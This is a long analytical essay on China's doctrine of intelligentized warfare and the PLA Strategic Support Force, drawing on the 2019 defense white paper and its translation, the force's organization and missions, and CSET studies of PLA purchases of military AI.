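# The PLA Strategic Support Force and China's doctrine of intelligentized warfare

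## What the 2019 defense white paper says about intelligentized war and the Strategic Support Force

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands it. Under the CMC, five theater commands would direct operations in a war. They are joint headquarters for the east, south, west, north and center of the country. The services (army, navy, air force and the missile arm, called the Rocket Force) raise and train the troops that theater commanders would use. A reorganization that Xi began in 2015 created both this structure and the Strategic Support Force (SSF). The SSF held most of the PLA's space, cyber and electronic-warfare units from December 2015 until the leadership dissolved it in April 2024.

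Chinese official texts divide military modernization into three stages, which Stokes (2024) defines in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment. Informatization (信息化) means linking that equipment to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization (智能化) means building artificial intelligence, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies into the joint force. Official English translations use "informationization" for the second stage and "intelligent" for the third. The word "intelligent" loses the sense of a process that the Chinese suffix 化 ("-ization") carries.

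The PLA's interest in intelligentized war and the Strategic Support Force comes partly from an older idea, information dominance, which means being able to gather, move and use information in war while denying this to the enemy. Masaaki Yatsuzuka traces the background in *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (2019), a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. After the Gulf War, PLA planners prepared for "local wars under high-tech conditions". Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, they prepared for local wars "under conditions of informatization", reasoning that information systems now tied together equipment, branches and command. If so, the side whose links keep working gains an advantage everywhere else. Some officers have since extended the idea to machine thinking. Wang Peng, a vice chief of staff of the Eastern Theater Command, wrote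 in 2019 of seizing "control of intelligence" (制智权), much as a military seizes control of the sea or the air. Intelligence here means the ability to think and decide, not spying.

The other idea is systems confrontation, the view that war is a contest between whole networks of sensors, commanders and weapons. A military that thinks this way does not need to match the enemy ship for ship. According to Stokes, the networking that makes US forces strong also makes them depend on one another, so an attacker can target the satellite and internet links, radio communications and supply systems that connect them. AI matters because the attacker has to find those weak points during the battle, and there is more data than human staffs can process in time. The concept does not require AI, though, since jamming the right relay could also break a connection.

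### The sentence on the changing form of war

On 24 July 2019, China's State Council Information Office published *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the country's first defense white paper in four years. Such papers are written partly for foreign readers, and the preface states the aim of helping the international community understand China's defense policy. Elsa Kania, in China Brief's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* (2019), argues that the paper is meant for signaling and propaganda and offers little real transparency. Because the PLA keeps its actual strategic guideline and operational regulations secret, the white paper is weak evidence of how the PLA plans to fight, though it is good evidence of what the leadership was willing to say publicly.

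The 2019 white paper discusses intelligentized war in its first chapter, as part of a survey of world trends. It lists AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things as technologies that militaries are adopting at an increasing pace. It describes weapons as becoming more precise at long range, more intelligent, stealthier and more often unmanned. In the sentence that analysts quote, it says that war is moving towards its informatized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The passage doesn't define intelligent warfare, so Yatsuzuka uses a 2018 description by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University. Li described integrated warfare based on the Internet of Things, fought with intelligent weapons and a matching strategy on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and "intellectual" domains. This definition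 is broad enough to cover nearly any military system that uses a computer.

The next paragraph of the white paper turns from the world to China. It says the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needs to improve its informatization. It adds that the PLA faces the risk of "technology surprise" and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The white paper thus announces the third stage of modernization while acknowledging that the PLA has not finished the first.

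Under the 2019 white paper, the PLA was to "generally achieve mechanization" and much improve its informatization by 2020. By 2035 it was to have basically modernized its theory, organization, personnel and weapons, and by the middle of the century to have become a "world-class" force. Intelligentization is not among these goals. It appears a few lines earlier, among the things on which "efforts will be made", with no date attached.

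The official English departs from the Chinese in several places that matter for this reading.

| Official English | Chinese | Closer rendering |
|---|---|---|
| war "is evolving in form towards informationized warfare" | 战争形态加速向信息化战争演变 | the form of war is evolving at an accelerating pace towards informatized war |
| "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" | 智能化战争初现端倪 | the first signs of intelligentized war have appeared |
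| "speed up the development of intelligent military" | 加快军事智能化发展 | speed up the intelligentization of the military |
| "Greater efforts have to be invested in military modernization" | 军队现代化水平与国家安全需求相比差距还很大 | the military's level of modernization is still far short of national security needs |
| "basically complete the modernization" by 2035 | 力争到2035年基本实现 | strive to basically achieve it by 2035 |

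The most important difference is in the second row, where the English text puts intelligentized war in the future, while the Chinese text describes its beginnings as already visible. Loose translation seems enough to explain the changes, without a policy of calming foreign readers, because they don't all make the text less alarming. Dropping "accelerating" makes the trend sound slower, but dropping "strive" makes the 2035 goal sound firmer.

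The Chinese phrase is more consistent with Yatsuzuka's view that intelligentization was already under way in 2019. His examples include a swarm of 67 drones that China unveiled at the Zhuhai air show in 2016 and a small Chinese drone that flew over the waters around the Senkaku Islands in May 2017. Japan administers the islands, and China claims them as the Diaoyu. He suggests that incidents like the Senkaku flight may be the warfare the PLA had in mind, but the evidence doesn't go that far. An aircraft without a crew may still be flown by remote control, and as Stokes points out, the lack of a crew is little indication of how far the aircraft can act by itself.

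### The paragraph on the Strategic Support Force

The white paper's fourth chapter gives each service a paragraph. Xinhuanet's bilingual edition, *新时代的中国国防(双语全文)* (2019), describes the SSF as "a new type of combat force" that protects national security and helps new combat capabilities grow. The English text lists supporting forces for battlefield environment, information, communications, information security, and new technology testing.

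The Chinese list has four items, but the translators split one of them, 信息通信保障 (information and communications support), into two. Four is probably the right count, because the translators treated 信息通信 as a single thing in the air force's paragraph, where they rendered 信息通信部队 as "communications forces", and Kania also gives four. The Chinese list ends with 等, which the translators left out. The word can mean "and others" or simply mark the end of a list. If it means "and others" here, the drafters were leaving room for units they preferred not to list.

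The 2019 white paper's paragraph on the SSF does not mention AI, space, cyber operations or electronic warfare, though the paper covers some of these subjects elsewhere. The third chapter has passages on space and cyberspace, but they refer to "China" or "China's armed forces" and never to the SSF. Electronic countermeasures troops appear in the list of air force units. The SSF paragraph also names no subordinate units, whereas the army's paragraph gives the numbers of all 13 of its group armies and the logistics force's paragraph names the five cities where it has its centers. The white paper comes closest to saying plainly what the SSF does in the third chapter's section on military training, which credits the force with "confrontational training in new domains".

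The Chinese text calls on the SSF to follow the requirement of military-civil fusion (军民融合), the program through which the PLA draws on selected private technology. The English version again uses a weaker phrase, "aligning civil and military endeavors".

Analysts who connect the SSF with intelligentized war therefore have to use other evidence. Kania states that the force brought together capabilities for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and cites earlier research on its organization. She also infers that the space mission had probably gone mainly to the SSF, because the 2015 white paper gave the air force an "air-space defense" role and the 2019 paper does not. Her conclusion may well be right, but this argument for it is weak, because the 2019 paper's paragraph on the air force still calls for "integrating air and space capabilities". She allows that the air force and the Rocket Force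 may have kept some part in physically attacking satellites.

Yatsuzuka goes further and reports that the SSF is thought to have the core role in intelligentized warfare. He cites the white paper's mention of new technology testing and the SSF's task of developing "new-type combat forces", which he takes to include weapons with AI and robotics. But the white paper uses the same Chinese phrase, 新型作战力量, a few paragraphs earlier for special operations, amphibious landings and long-range transport, so the phrase covers whatever the PLA was newly building. In February 2024 Stokes told Congress that the SSF "appears to control the lion's share" of the PLA's resources and authority for AI development. If true, that would be a much firmer link than anything in the white paper, but it is a claim about budgets and offices, and Stokes qualifies it with "appears".

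The more persuasive argument for linking the SSF to intelligentized warfare is based on what the force did. Systems confrontation requires sensing the battlefield, transmitting the data and processing it quickly, and a force that held satellites and networks would supply much of what any military AI needs. The link is still an inference, because the white paper does not assign the SSF that role.

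### The wording from 2015 to 2026

The 2019 white paper added the idea that intelligentized war is a form of war in its own right. The 2015 white paper had used the word "intelligent" to describe weapons. As Kania notes, it described a trend towards weapons that were "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned". On war itself, Yatsuzuka quotes the 2015 text as "the form of war is accelerating its evolution to informationization", with no mention of intelligentized war in that sentence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right to find intelligentization already in the 2015 paper.

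The white paper repeats almost word for word Xi's call, in his report to the 19th Party Congress in autumn 2017, for "speeding up development of intelligent military". Yatsuzuka found the phrase "intelligent warfare" in Chinese journals and newspapers from about 2017, and dated the surge of debate to that autumn. Much of the early discussion was about catching up. For example, a December 2017 commentary in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, warned readers about a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian plan. Yatsuzuka judged that the PLA's own debate had still not made clear how intelligentized war differed from informatized war. He nevertheless thought that the strategic guideline, which the PLA seems to have revised around January 2019, already took intelligentized war into account. Kania treated such a revision as something that might happen "someday". Outsiders cannot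 settle the point because the guideline is secret.

In October 2020, Xi called for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, according to *習近平主政時期武器裝備現代化發展* (Chen, Chang and Wu, 2022), a Taiwanese military study of Chinese weapons modernization. The white paper had called for integrating mechanization and informatization and, in a separate clause, for speeding up intelligentization. Stokes reads the new wording as a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, and as a decision to work on the stages simultaneously instead of in sequence. He also cites a December 2020 commentary whose title describes mechanization as "basically accomplished", which would mean that the leadership considered its 2020 target met. At the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi asked for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

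The 2019 paper still appears to be the latest defense white paper, so later official wording has to come from Party documents, speeches and the military press. The most authoritative recent text is from 30 July 2026, when Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernization. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for further work on the network information system, the PLA's term for the shared networks, data and software that joint operations rely on. The purpose was "to gradually establish an intelligent military system".

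In Xinhua's Chinese report, *强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), Xi's remarks concern the five-year plan period that runs to 2030, and the last phrase is 逐步构建智能化军事体系 ("build an intelligentized military system step by step"). Xi had called for speed (加快) in 2017, so "step by step" (逐步) is a slower pace. It need not mean a smaller ambition, because the goal has grown from intelligentization as one line of development to a whole intelligentized system. The same sentence also mentions the networks of the informatization stage, which evidently still need work.

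On the same day, the defense ministry took a different line in public. A reporter asked whether China was courting developing countries in order to write the rules for military AI and restrain the United States. The spokesman Jiang Bin answered that China firmly opposes stretching the idea of national security, politicizing and weaponizing AI, and starting a new AI arms race, according to Wang Chuntao (2026) in the Xinhua report *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题发布消息并答记者问*. His statement sets no limit on what the PLA builds. It may also contradict the Politburo session less than it appears to, since Jiang did not renounce military AI and "weaponizing" could mean using technology policy against other countries.

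Articles in PLA Daily's theory pages that autumn discussed difficulties more openly. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026), or "Military Rules Before Algorithms", printed on 1 October, opens by describing intelligentized war as still at the stage of 初现端倪 ("first signs"), the same four characters the white paper used seven years earlier. It argues that a technical lead does not turn into fighting power by itself, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an essay of 24 October on trends in intelligentization, starts from the opposite position, citing Engels's remark that new military technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

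Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) give the fullest account in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, which PLA Daily ran on 12 November. They expect intelligentization to come in three phases. At first the PLA adds AI to an otherwise unchanged structure, collecting data and building trust between people and machines. Past a certain scale, the structure has to change to include flatter command, mixed units from several domains, and partial autonomy. In the last phase, the system senses, decides and adapts largely by itself. Commanders would set rules of engagement and limits of authority in advance, and a large number of "micro decision centers" would then act within those rules without waiting for orders.

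Sheng and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the role of humans. They describe humans first approving each step, then supervising and intervening when needed, and finally perhaps standing outside the decision loop. Yet they also make humans the final arbiters and end by demanding that humans keep ultimate control. The practical safeguards they propose are more modest, consisting of human review points in the decision chain and an automatic handover to human judgment when the system's confidence is low. They worry about opaque models, poisoned data, and one node's failure spreading through the whole network. Signed essays like this are not binding policy, but the armed forces' newspaper publishes them deliberately.

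On 25 November Zhang Xicheng (2026) wrote in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, also in PLA Daily, that some units have the new equipment in service but still plan and command by old habit, using intelligentized platforms with the thinking of mechanized war. In 2019 the complaint was a shortage of modern equipment. Zhang writes that even the most advanced machine is a "technology ornament" where data do not flow between systems and trained people are lacking.

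## What the Strategic Support Force was built to do

Until the end of 2015, four general departments in Beijing ran the PLA, and two of them did most of the work that later went to the SSF. The General Armaments Department launched satellites and controlled them in orbit. Within the General Staff Department, the Second Department analyzed satellite images, the Third intercepted foreign signals and broke into foreign computer networks, and the Fourth jammed radars and attacked networks. Xi's reorganization dissolved all four departments, and on 31 December 2015 the PLA began moving most of the units that did this work into the SSF.

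Much of what outsiders know about the move comes from Costello and McReynolds's *China's Strategic Support Force* (2018), a US National Defense University monograph. They describe the PLA's method as "bricks, not clay". The PLA took whole units and gave them new names and superiors, but left their addresses, phone numbers and key staff as they were. Costello and McReynolds could therefore trace units by searching hundreds of public tenders, contracts and research papers for old addresses and phone numbers under new unit names. They also used the five-digit cover numbers that replace units' real names in public documents, since the SSF had its own block, 32001 to 32099. This method is good at showing that a unit changed hands but much weaker at showing what the unit did afterwards, and they mostly assume that people kept doing their old jobs.

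### Two departments and a communications base

| Part of the SSF | Main units and their origin | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Space Systems Department | Launch centers, satellite control centers and tracking ships from General Armaments; satellite reconnaissance, communications and positioning units from the General Staff | Launching satellites, controlling them and using what they collect |
| Network Systems Department | The Third Department and jamming and network-attack units of the Fourth, both from the General Staff | Intercepting signals, cyber espionage and attack, electronic warfare |
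| Information Communication Base | A communications organization from the General Staff, which first spent some time under the new Joint Staff Department | Running the PLA's shared communications networks |

The Space Systems Department took over nearly all of the PLA's space organizations, but the office in charge of crewed spaceflight went elsewhere. Costello and McReynolds could not determine who would fire missiles at satellites, a mission the air force and the missile troops had also wanted.

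The Network Systems Department was essentially the old Third Department with higher status and more work. The Third Department's core was its twelve "technical reconnaissance bureaus", which did the intercepting and much of the hacking. In 2018 Costello and McReynolds could fully confirm the transfer of only three, which they attributed to gaps in the public record. A year later Ni and Gill (2019), in *The People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force*, reported that the new department had absorbed most of the twelve. The Fourth Department's headquarters went to the Joint Staff Department, which serves the CMC, to oversee cyber and electronic warfare across the whole PLA, while at least some of its jamming brigades went to the SSF. The army, navy and air force also kept their own interception and jamming units.

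The SSF's third component, the organization that ran the PLA's communications, joined late. In the first round of reforms, it stayed under the Joint Staff Department as the Information Support Base. J. Michael Dahm, a fellow at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, told a US congressional commission that the PLA probably moved the base to the SSF in 2017 or 2018, during the second round of reforms, and renamed it the Information Communication Base (*China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*, 2024). (C4ISR is the military abbreviation for command, communications, computer and intelligence systems.) The base's brigades, spread around the country, support the theater commands.

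The transfer helps explain a disagreement about cyber defense. Costello and McReynolds found it odd that the PLA had left network defense outside the SSF, with the communications base. Ni and Gill thought both attack and defense had probably come under the SSF. If the base's network-defense center moved with it, as Dahm thinks it may have, each account could have been right when it was written. Dahm is less sure where the base stood inside the SSF. He treats it as a possible third branch, ranked below the two departments, but says it may have belonged to the Network Systems Department.

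Dahm estimates that the whole force had between 200,000 and 250,000 people, or 10 to 12 percent of a PLA of two million. He starts from a public 2009 US estimate that the Third Department alone had over 130,000 people, then adds the other units and some growth. His total is uncertain because the starting figure was already six years old when the SSF was created, and he gives no counts for the units he adds. If the estimate is about right, the SSF was larger than almost any NATO member's entire armed forces, and more than half of its people came from signals interception.

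### Why support and attack went together

Costello and McReynolds say the force had two missions. The first, information support, was to supply the rest of the PLA with satellite images, intercepted signals, navigation, maps and satellite communications. The SSF's first commander, Gao Jin, called this an "information umbrella" over the other forces. The Rocket Force would fire a long-range missile, for instance, but would depend on the SSF to find the target, help guide the missile and check the damage.

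The second mission, information operations, was to attack the enemy's information. The SSF would combine space, cyber and electronic warfare early in a conflict to paralyze the enemy's networks of sensors and commanders. The two missions correspond to the two halves of information dominance.

One reason to combine spying and attack in one force is that hackers need a way into the enemy's network for either, and an attack often exposes it. Before 2015, the Third Department did the spying and the Fourth did the attacking, and the PLA planned to unite them under one command only in wartime. Costello and McReynolds argue that a single commander could decide whether a given way in was more useful for spying or for attack. They add that a wartime merger would come too late, because hackers have to find and test weaknesses continually in peacetime.

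Costello (2018) gives a different reason in testimony also titled *China's Strategic Support Force*. As the PLA operates farther from China, it relies more on satellites and long-distance links, which gives it the same weakness it hopes to exploit in US forces. He argues that with both missions in one organization, the PLA's ability to defend these links can keep up with its reliance on them.

Dahm's testimony has an example in which the missions are hard to tell apart. The PLA could stop a US warship from using satellite communications by jamming the satellite. But if the crew believe that the PLA can locate their transmissions and fire a missile at the source, they may switch off the transmitter themselves. The PLA's good sensors would then have the same effect as jamming. The crew could respond by setting up false signals elsewhere, so the advantage is not guaranteed.

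The argument about hacking convincingly supports merging the Third and Fourth Departments, but it doesn't explain why the SSF also needed launch sites and satellites. Chinese strategists had called for a space force as early as 2007 and, after the United States formed its Cyber Command in 2009, for a Chinese equivalent. Costello and McReynolds found no clear precedent in Chinese writing for combining space and cyber in one service-like force. They think, based on what a PLA source told Costello, that the idea came from US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for both. Unlike the American command, which borrowed its units from the services, the SSF owned and trained its units and directed their operations. This made it an exception to the division of labor between services and theater commands. Chinese commentators defended the exception as a way to avoid duplicated programs and fights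 over money.

### Following a ship from satellite to theater command

Suppose a foreign destroyer sails into the Philippine Sea and the Eastern Theater Command wants to locate it. In testimony a month before the SSF was dissolved, Dahm named a likely unit for most of the steps involved, but the evidence varies a great deal from step to step.

First, someone has to direct a satellite to look. Dahm thinks that such orders "very likely" went through the Xi'an Satellite Control Center, part of the Space Systems Department. The center's place in the SSF and its nationwide network of satellite control stations are well documented, but its role in handling requests to find particular ships is an inference. When a satellite in low orbit is out of sight of China, relay satellites can carry the order up and the data back.

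The satellite then takes a picture. China has two Gaofen-13 satellites, officially civilian, that each stay above a fixed point on the equator and can watch a wide area continuously. They reportedly resolve details of about 15 meters, so a 150-meter destroyer would be about ten pixels long. That is enough to notice a ship but hardly enough to tell whose it is. The Space Systems Department's Aerospace Reconnaissance Bureau was probably responsible for examining the picture. In April 2016 its chief, Zhou Zhixin, reappeared as the head of "a certain bureau" of the SSF, which is good evidence that the bureau had moved there, though not of how it handled any particular image.

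Meanwhile the destroyer is using its radar and radios. Dahm judges that the PLA has at least three satellites in high orbit that can pick up such signals and locate their source. The Network Systems Department's bureaus would interpret them. That conclusion is safe for signals intercepted by ground stations, which the Third Department used to interpret, but less so for signals intercepted by satellites. The Third Department's 12th Bureau had collected signals from space, but Costello and McReynolds could not tell which of the two SSF departments had received the bureau. Ni and Gill put it in the Network Systems Department. Dahm says only that the satellites' intercepts "may flow" to the bureaus there.

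The next step is data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture of what is where. The image gives a good position but a poor identification. The radar signal can identify the type of ship, because each kind of radar has recognizable characteristics, but may give only a rough position. An analyst has to decide whether the two reports concern the same vessel. If the image is half an hour old and the destroyer can make 30 knots, it could now be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its position in the image. On a busy sea route, that circle may hold many ships. Dahm guesses that the Network Systems Department's bureaus combined satellite intercepts with those from the ground, and that the Aerospace Reconnaissance Bureau may have brought the different kinds of intelligence together.

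Finally, the picture has to reach the theater command. Costello and McReynolds found a public record of an SSF "Eastern Base", and Dahm lists five such bases with names that match the five theaters. He draws them as hubs that passed requests up to the SSF and intelligence back down, but calls the arrangement "notional" and says it needs further research. The data would probably travel over the PLA's own fiber-optic network, which the Information Communication Base appears to have maintained. Commanders would then see the picture on the integrated command platform, the software that PLA headquarters use to share information and plan. Dahm thinks the Information Communication Base probably ran this too.

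So there is good evidence for who owned the satellites and who intercepted signals, but very little for who combined the reports. AI would help most with combining them. China had more than 359 reconnaissance satellites by January 2024, over three times as many as in 2018, according to testimony by General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command that Dahm quotes. People cannot compare every ship in every image with every intercepted signal, but software can at least propose the likely matches and leave the doubtful ones to an analyst.

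The SSF looked like the natural home for such software because it held both streams of data and, after the communications base arrived, much of the network to deliver the results. Costello and McReynolds also expected the force to take the lead in compiling identifying features of foreign military equipment, such as radar signatures, heat signatures and image profiles, from years of observation. Such a collection is close to the large set of labeled examples a developer needs to train a recognition system. It is not known whether the SSF used it this way.

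This advantage had limits. The air force operated the over-the-horizon radars that can detect ships up to 3,000 kilometers from the coast, and the air force and navy flew the patrol aircraft. The reforms also made the SSF responsible for collecting technical intelligence but not for the final analysis. The Joint Staff Department's Intelligence Bureau still combined all sources for the high command, and the theater commands had their own intelligence bureaus. An AI system meant to assemble the complete picture could just as well have belonged to one of these bureaus.

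Direct evidence of AI work inside the SSF is modest, and none of the following shows a system in use. Costello cites a 2017 paper on preparing battlefield data for "intelligent analysis", co-written by Guo Rui, who worked in the Fifth Bureau of what the paper calls the SSF's Third Department. The SSF also funded at least two papers that year on data links, the connections over which military units exchange information automatically. In March 2019 the Chinese Institute for Command and Control invited entries for an exhibition of new technology at the Information Communication Base.

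Costello lists developing new capabilities as the SSF's third mission, after support and information operations. He compares the force to the Second Artillery, the Rocket Force's predecessor, which made rapid progress with missiles under the CMC's direct control. Analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Strategic Support Force* thought the SSF was becoming critical to preparations for intelligentized war. But they also thought it relied heavily on civilian work in areas such as AI, which they saw as a weakness because US technology restrictions could hurt it. This reliance suggests that the SSF acquired AI from others more than it developed its own.

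### How far the parts worked together

The SSF's role in psychological warfare may have been smaller than many accounts suggest. The force inherited the 311 Base, a psychological-warfare unit, from the General Political Department, and Costello and McReynolds took this as a possible sign of a larger operational role for psychological warfare. Chen (2022) likewise described the SSF's emerging capabilities in this field to a US congressional commission. In a note to *A Disturbance in the Force* (2024), Dahm argues that Western assessments "probably overstate" the SSF's leading role. The 311 Base seems to target only public opinion in Taiwan, and he finds very little evidence that the SSF controlled such operations against anyone else. Dahm's argument is stronger, because the case for a broad mission depends so heavily on one unit. But the two sides disagree less than it seems, since Costello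 and McReynolds put a question mark beside psychological operations in their own chart of the force.

A more serious criticism is that the SSF never became one organization. China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024) concludes that the expected benefits of joining space and cyber units "failed to materialize". The force apparently never created bases or mid-level headquarters that combined the two, and the communications units that arrived later also stayed largely separate. Dahm mentions reports that all three components operated fairly independently of the SSF's central staff, but his only source is a January 2024 newspaper article.

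Costello and McReynolds anticipated the difficulty in 2018, when they described the merger of the old Third and Fourth Departments as largely a change of names. The two departments had separate career paths for officers and technicians, and the space units had brought their own data sources, plans and equipment. This "bricks, not clay" approach of moving whole units is quick and keeps them working, but it also preserves their habits.

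The PLA's system of grades made the problem harder to fix. Every organization has a grade, which matters more than its commander's rank in determining whom it can command. Several launch bases already had the grade of a corps, so the Space Systems Department needed a grade one step higher to command them. The Network Systems Department then received the same grade for parity. But the SSF's Staff Department, which was supposed to direct operations, also had this grade, so it had little power to make either department follow its orders. Ni and Gill concluded that the two departments probably bypassed the Staff Department and reported directly to the SSF's headquarters. China Brief points out that the second round of reforms would have been a good opportunity to change the grades, but the PLA left them unchanged.

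This may have mattered less at the top than the organization chart suggests, because the heads of both departments were also deputy commanders of the SSF and could settle disputes at that level. It would have mattered more in daily work. In the example of the destroyer, one department had the image and the other most likely had the intercepted signal. Combining them required either an agreement between equals or an order from the SSF's commander, who could hardly rule on every ship. The departments may well have had standing arrangements for sharing data, and shared software can connect two departments that have no common headquarters. China Brief acknowledges that how the forces deal with each other in operations remains opaque.

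## What the PLA has tried to buy: AI for intelligence and command

Procurement records are one way to check how far the doctrine of intelligentized war has turned into equipment. The PLA and China's state-owned defense companies publish many of their purchases so that firms can compete for the work. A request shows that a unit wanted something, and a contract is stronger evidence because the buyer has agreed to pay a particular company for it, but neither shows that the product worked. CSET, a Georgetown research group, has published three studies of these records, one on contracts from 2020 and two on notices from 2023 and 2024.

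### Contracts from 2020

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 notices that appeared between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contracts for equipment, including software, and 18,354 of the contracts were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner. These ranged from toilet seats to complete combat drones. To find the AI contracts, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and used an AI research assistant. They found 343, about 1.9 percent of the 18,354.

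That share could be too high or too low. One of the keywords was "automatic", and the study counted most equipment that the buyer called "intelligent", so some of the 343 contracts probably involve little that an engineer would call AI. But about 2,500 of the contract announcements were confidential or secret, and the most sensitive AI work may be among them. The share also largely reflects buying by industry, since the services awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. Most of the others came from state-owned defense companies, and the rest from theater commands and military research institutes.

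CSET estimates that the PLA likely spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military, and calls this a minimum. The figure is close to 1.9 percent of China's equipment spending, if equipment still made up 41 percent of the official $209 billion defense budget, as it did in 2017. If CSET calculated it that way, it assumed that an AI contract costs about as much as any other contract, which is doubtful because the others include both ball bearings and aircraft. CSET also credits the PLA with "extraordinary progress" in buying AI, but it has only one eight-month sample and no earlier period to compare it with.

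Fedasiuk and colleagues sort the purchases into seven uses: command and control, target recognition, intelligence analysis, information warfare, autonomous vehicles, training, and logistics. The PLA seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, information warfare, predictive maintenance (predicting when machines will break so they can be repaired first), and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. Command and control is missing from these priorities, although faster command is much of what the doctrine is meant to achieve. This may be because the study mainly covers off-the-shelf products. A firm that predicts engine failures for airlines can do the same for an air force, whereas command software depends on secret procedures and data. The PLA may also have developed command software in its own institutes, in which case there might be no public contract.

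We can learn little about the SSF from these totals. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat it as a service branch, so the 3,726 contracts include its public equipment contracts. The SSF therefore awarded at most a fifth of the public contracts, but that limit is for all equipment and may not hold for AI alone.

### Requests from 2023 and 2024

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The difference between this number and the 343 contracts does not measure growth in military AI, because the later study counts requests instead of contracts, covers three times as many months, and includes data collection and labeling. The requests also cover manufacturing robots, virtual-reality equipment and other things that Probasco and colleagues mostly leave for later papers.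 They do not say how many of the requests concern intelligence and command.

Many of the PLA's requests for AI in intelligence and command are for data fusion. The simplest projects would use AI to clean up a weak signal from a single sensor. More demanding ones would combine several sensors to find and identify an object, usually on the ground and seen from the air or space. The most ambitious would combine data from very different sources, such as drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites (even foreign-owned ones), to follow several moving objects at once.

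One request was for "automatic correlation of multi-source intelligence based on target location". This is nearly the matching problem in the destroyer example, where the SSF's two departments probably held the image and the radar signal separately. Eight or nine years after the PLA put those departments in one force, at least one unit was still trying to buy software to do the matching. The unit may only have wanted better software than it had, but the request suggests that the PLA had not yet solved the problem.

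A notable number of the intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) requests concern the sea. Much of this work would establish what is normal, since software can flag an unusual ship or sound only once it has a record of the usual ones. The PLA asked for models of routine shipping traffic, based on the position signals that most vessels broadcast, and for predictions of tides, currents, waves and fog. It also wanted to chart underwater noise, temperature and salinity, which affect how well sonar works. Probasco and colleagues connect the undersea requests with China's worry about American submarines. They admit that the same data can serve fishing or research, but assume a military or security purpose because the PLA is the customer. That assumption is fair for the program as a whole, though some requests, such as fog prediction, meet needs that any navy has.

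The PLA also sought AI tools to help analysts by translating English and Ukrainian documents, recognizing foreign leaders' voices, and writing routine weekly and monthly reports. Current language models can do much of this, so these requests were probably among the easier ones to satisfy.

The PLA has also sought decision support systems, which sort information, make predictions or propose plans for a commander, who then decides. Some were meant for high-level staffs and would gather news, social media posts and business data to try to predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. At least one was meant to help operational commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". Probasco and colleagues worry that such software might misinterpret a foreign government's signals and mislead Chinese leaders. If a navy moved ships as a limited warning, for instance, the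 software could classify the movement as preparation for an attack. The researchers recommend that Washington discuss these systems with Beijing, though they don't expect a binding agreement.

Other systems support targeting. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps. The first three are finding a target, fixing its location and identity, and tracking it. The last three are choosing a weapon and the moment to use it, engaging, and assessing the result. Most of the targeting requests cover the first three, and a few cover the last. This suggests the PLA wanted AI mainly to help it find and track targets, and much less to help it choose when to fire. However, the distinction between targeting and surveillance is uncertain, because Probasco and colleagues made it partly by looking for the word "target". The Chinese word 目标 can also mean "object", and 目标检测 is the ordinary term for object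 detection, including in civilian computer vision. They acknowledge this ambiguity for the requests about space, but it could affect others too.

Much of the rest is ordinary security technology, such as license plate readers, face recognition for base gates, and perimeter alarms. Several requests were for tools to check phones and online accounts for gambling, risky apps, or the use of software to bypass China's internet controls. The people being monitored may be the PLA's own personnel, but the wording is often unclear.

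### Small projects and an unnamed buyer

Most of the requests had relatively small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was experimenting widely and had low expectations for any single project. This is a sensible way to buy a technology that changes quickly, since a unit can drop a failed project without losing much money. Probasco and colleagues cite the PLA's pace as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing.

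A three-month project can produce a better ship detector, but it can hardly produce software that a theater command, a fleet and a missile brigade all use. The RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization. Hundreds of separate purchases could hinder integration unless someone makes the products exchange data. The PLA Daily writer who complained of machines as "technology ornaments" had this sort of failure in mind. The small projects may also be trials for a larger classified program, in which case the public notices would show only the cheap first stage.

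The study has other limits, most of which Probasco and colleagues state themselves. The requests they reviewed are all unclassified. They don't count requests by purpose, because many notices are vague and others cover several tasks at once, so they identify "concentrations of effort" by judgment. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most importantly, the requests show only what the PLA wanted, and the researchers have no information on which projects succeeded or entered service.

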